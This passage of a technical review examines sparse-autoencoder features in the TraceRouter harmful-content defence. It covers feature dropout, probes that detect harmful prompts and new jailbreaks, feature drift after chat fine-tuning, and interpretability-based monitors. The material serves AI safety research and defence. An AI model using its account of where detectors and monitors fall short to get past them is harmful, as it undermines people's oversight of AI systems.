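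Keeping more features per input improved reconstruction but made rare features less reliable. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

Adding a training term that keeps active features ranked above their competitors on paraphrases raised rare-feature sensitivity on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555. But on Gemma-2-9B, sensitivity fell by 0.8 percentage points.

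Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend at a fixed dictionary size, with average sensitivity rising when more features were active. But the two studies measure different things. Huang and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens in a text before they check which features fire, while their autoencoder is trained to reconstruct individual tokens. Their "rare" features are also common by the standards of the larger autoencoder, where about 107 of a million features are active at a time and a typical one fires on roughly 0.01% of tokens.

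Unreliable firing can distort which features TraceRouter selects. If a feature for a dangerous subject fails to fire on half the harmful prompts, its average strength falls by about half, and so does its ΔWFS.

### Features without an obvious topic

An autoencoder's loss measures how accurately it reproduces activations, regardless of what they mean. Suppose a layer carries a signal of strength 10 for a token's position in the sentence and a signal of strength 1 for harmfulness, in directions at right angles. Omitting the position signal adds 100 to the squared error, but omitting the harmfulness signal adds only 1. Training therefore strongly favors features for position, even if the researcher wants features for harm.

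Some features mainly help direct the model's attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* identified such features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the models' weights. Some change which other tokens a token attends to, and others change how much attention a token receives. Removing either kind of feature changed the relevant attention pattern far more than removing a matched feature did. The median ratios were between 43 and 2,161 for the first kind and between 9 and 37 for the second.

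The study also looked for features that promote a coherent group of output tokens, meaning tokens that are few in number, similar in spelling, and similar in the model's representation. On average, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models met all three criteria. That share depends heavily on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of one layer. A "harmful request" feature could also fail the test, because it needn't promote any particular group of words. The result therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of features are meaningless, or that the training objective shapes features more than meaning does.

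Attention features could matter for TraceRouter, which chooses its onset layer based on the attention between adjectives and nouns. A feature at that layer might help "knife" attend to the adjective that describes it. If the harmful prompts contained more adjectives than the harmless ones, ΔWFS could select this feature even though it has nothing to do with harm.

### Detecting harmful intent with and without features

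Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features help detect prompts with harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks absent from the detector's training data. They expected a detector that used only a few features to generalise well, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the layer's activations. The detectors were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. The tests also included harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

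The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data, so it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost every time. No single feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between single features and the linear probe.

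A sparse autoencoder can lose an entire concept even when its reconstruction error is small. If an activation vector has length 10, its squared length is 100, and an autoencoder that captures 99% of this leaves a remainder with a squared length of 1. A harmfulness signal of strength 0.3 has a squared length of 0.09, so all of it could be in the remainder.

Smith and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder loses information by training one linear probe on its reconstructions and another on the original activations. The table shows how much worse the probe trained on reconstructions performed.

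| Autoencoder | Training data | Similar test data | New data and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar data but much larger on new jailbreaks, which matter most for safety. The features therefore lacked some useful information about harmful intent, and a better way of choosing features could not recover it.

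Small feature sets may also have performed poorly because the autoencoder represents the relevant concepts imprecisely, or because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes.

Features were useful for finding mistakes in the data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. ΔWFS would have given that feature a negative score, but the feature could have ranked near the top if the questions had been in the harmful set. The researchers removed such differences before comparing the detectors, which probably helped the linear probe too.

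Smith and colleagues note that Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, finding across many datasets that features rarely beat ordinary probes. Bricken and colleagues, however, found that features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. After these results, the DeepMind team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring unexpected behaviour.

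The linear probe's success shows that information about harmful intent is easy to read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can't replace tracing because it doesn't follow a signal into later layers, but it could replace the autoencoder in the step where TraceRouter looks for harm at one layer.

### Fine-tuning changes what features do

A feature's label can also go out of date. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* (2026) that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests mostly changes when existing features fire. For instance, a feature that fires on legal warnings in the base model might fire on dangerous requests in the chat version.

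When autoencoders trained on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families were applied to the chat versions, the share of variation they failed to explain rose by about 7–8%. Roughly 5% was due to the switch to chat data and the rest to the change of model. The features learned from the base models could therefore still describe most of the chat models' activations.

However, different features were active in the two models. The researchers selected tokens whose activations differed substantially between the base and chat models, about 13–17% of all tokens. For each one, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. Some of this difference may come from the Top-K cut-off, since even small changes in activations can replace one feature with another.

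One study ranked the features of Gemma 2 2B by the difference in their average strength between harmful and harmless prompts, much as ΔWFS does. Only 5 of the base model's top 64 features were also in the chat model's top 64. Interventions based on the chat model's list had a strong effect on refusals, while those based on the base model's list had a much weaker one.

The evidence doesn't rule out new features. Autoencoders trained on the chat models reconstructed those models' activations better, even with only a quarter as much training data, and some of that advantage could come from concepts that the base model lacked.

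Drift limits how far researchers can reuse a trace. Shi and colleagues write that each architecture needs a new autoencoder and a new trace, but that models with the same frozen component, such as a text encoder, can share them. Results from Galichin and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model also needs a new trace, even when its architecture is unchanged.

### Does TraceRouter need its autoencoder?

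In the first TraceRouter paper, the autoencoder's width hardly affects the defence success rate (DSR), but the test covers only widths of 16 to 128 features per neuron, which leaves out the paper's stated width of four. The CLIP score also barely changes, from 31.24 to 31.28. The differences in DSR are smaller than the variation between random seeds that Shi and colleagues later reported for this method.

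The paper's main results for Stable Diffusion, a DSR of 99.2% and a CLIP score of 31.27, are identical to those for a width of 32, so they may come from an autoencoder with 24,576 features instead of the stated 3,072.

Shi and colleagues take the stable results as evidence that the method finds robust features. But the results would also be stable if the choice of dictionary hardly affected which neurons the method selects, and the formulas give a reason to expect this. On the natural reading of ΔWFS, as a difference in a feature's average strength, it follows that

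average x̂ (harmful) − average x̂ (harmless) = Σ ΔWFS(i) dᵢ

For example, take a violence feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and a surgery feature with direction (0.8, −0.6). The violence feature's average strength is 2 on harmful prompts and 0.2 on harmless ones, while the surgery feature's is 0.5 on both. Leaving out the constant, the average reconstructions are (2.0, 0.9) for harmful prompts and (0.56, −0.18) for harmless ones, a difference of (1.44, 1.08). The ΔWFS values are 1.8 for violence and 0 for surgery, and multiplying each by its feature's direction and adding the results gives the same difference, (1.44, 1.08).

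If the autoencoder reconstructs activations well, this sum is close to the difference between the average original activations, which researchers can calculate without an autoencoder. Splitting or absorption changes the individual terms but has little effect on the total. The dictionary affects which source neurons TraceRouter selects mainly because the method keeps only the top features and, on the simplest reading of its formula, weights them equally. If a few features account for most of the total, many dictionaries could lead to nearly the same neurons.

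TraceRouter++ complicates this explanation. Its gentler final step still worked well with a poorly chosen onset layer in Stable Diffusion, but its results did depend on the width.

Neither paper tests the method without an autoencoder. The closest evidence is in TraceRouter++, where reduced scores that rank later neurons by their activity alone lose only about one percentage point on LLaMA3. Those rankings don't use the autoencoder's features, but the defence still appears to edit source neurons that the autoencoder helped to choose.

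Shi and colleagues also credit the autoencoder with part of TraceRouter's advantage over circuit breakers on LLaVA, where TraceRouter's DSR was 99.6% and that of circuit breakers was 97.3%. But the two defences differ in almost every other respect, so this comparison can't isolate the autoencoder's contribution. A more direct test would be to choose the source neurons by the difference in average activation, leave the rest of TraceRouter unchanged, and compare the results.

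### Tracing individual neurons

TraceRouter separates concepts into features, then partly mixes them again when it returns to neurons. If individual neurons are often interpretable, a method could avoid this by looking for harmful content in neurons from the start. Cammarata's argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* supports this approach. So does Shone and Dunlap's finding that an MLP neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, reported in the first part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*.

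TraceRouter appears to trace residual-stream coordinates in Stable Diffusion, not MLP neurons. Even if each MLP neuron has one clear function, a residual-stream coordinate can combine contributions from thousands of neurons.

Cammarata also treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, which TraceRouter doesn't. If a neuron represents violence when positive and grammar when negative, reversing its sign replaces a violence signal with a grammar signal, whereas setting it to zero would only remove the violence signal.

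The feature influence score (FIS) could account for this by scoring each side separately. The neuron in the earlier example stays at 4 on half the prompts and moves from −1 to −3 on the other half. Its ordinary FIS is 2. Scored separately, the positive side gets 2 × 0 = 0, because it never changes, and the negative side gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The separate scores correctly show that the sources affect only the negative side.

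Researchers would still have to find out what each neuron does and whether the model uses it to produce harmful output. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was easier. Anthropic already bases production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.
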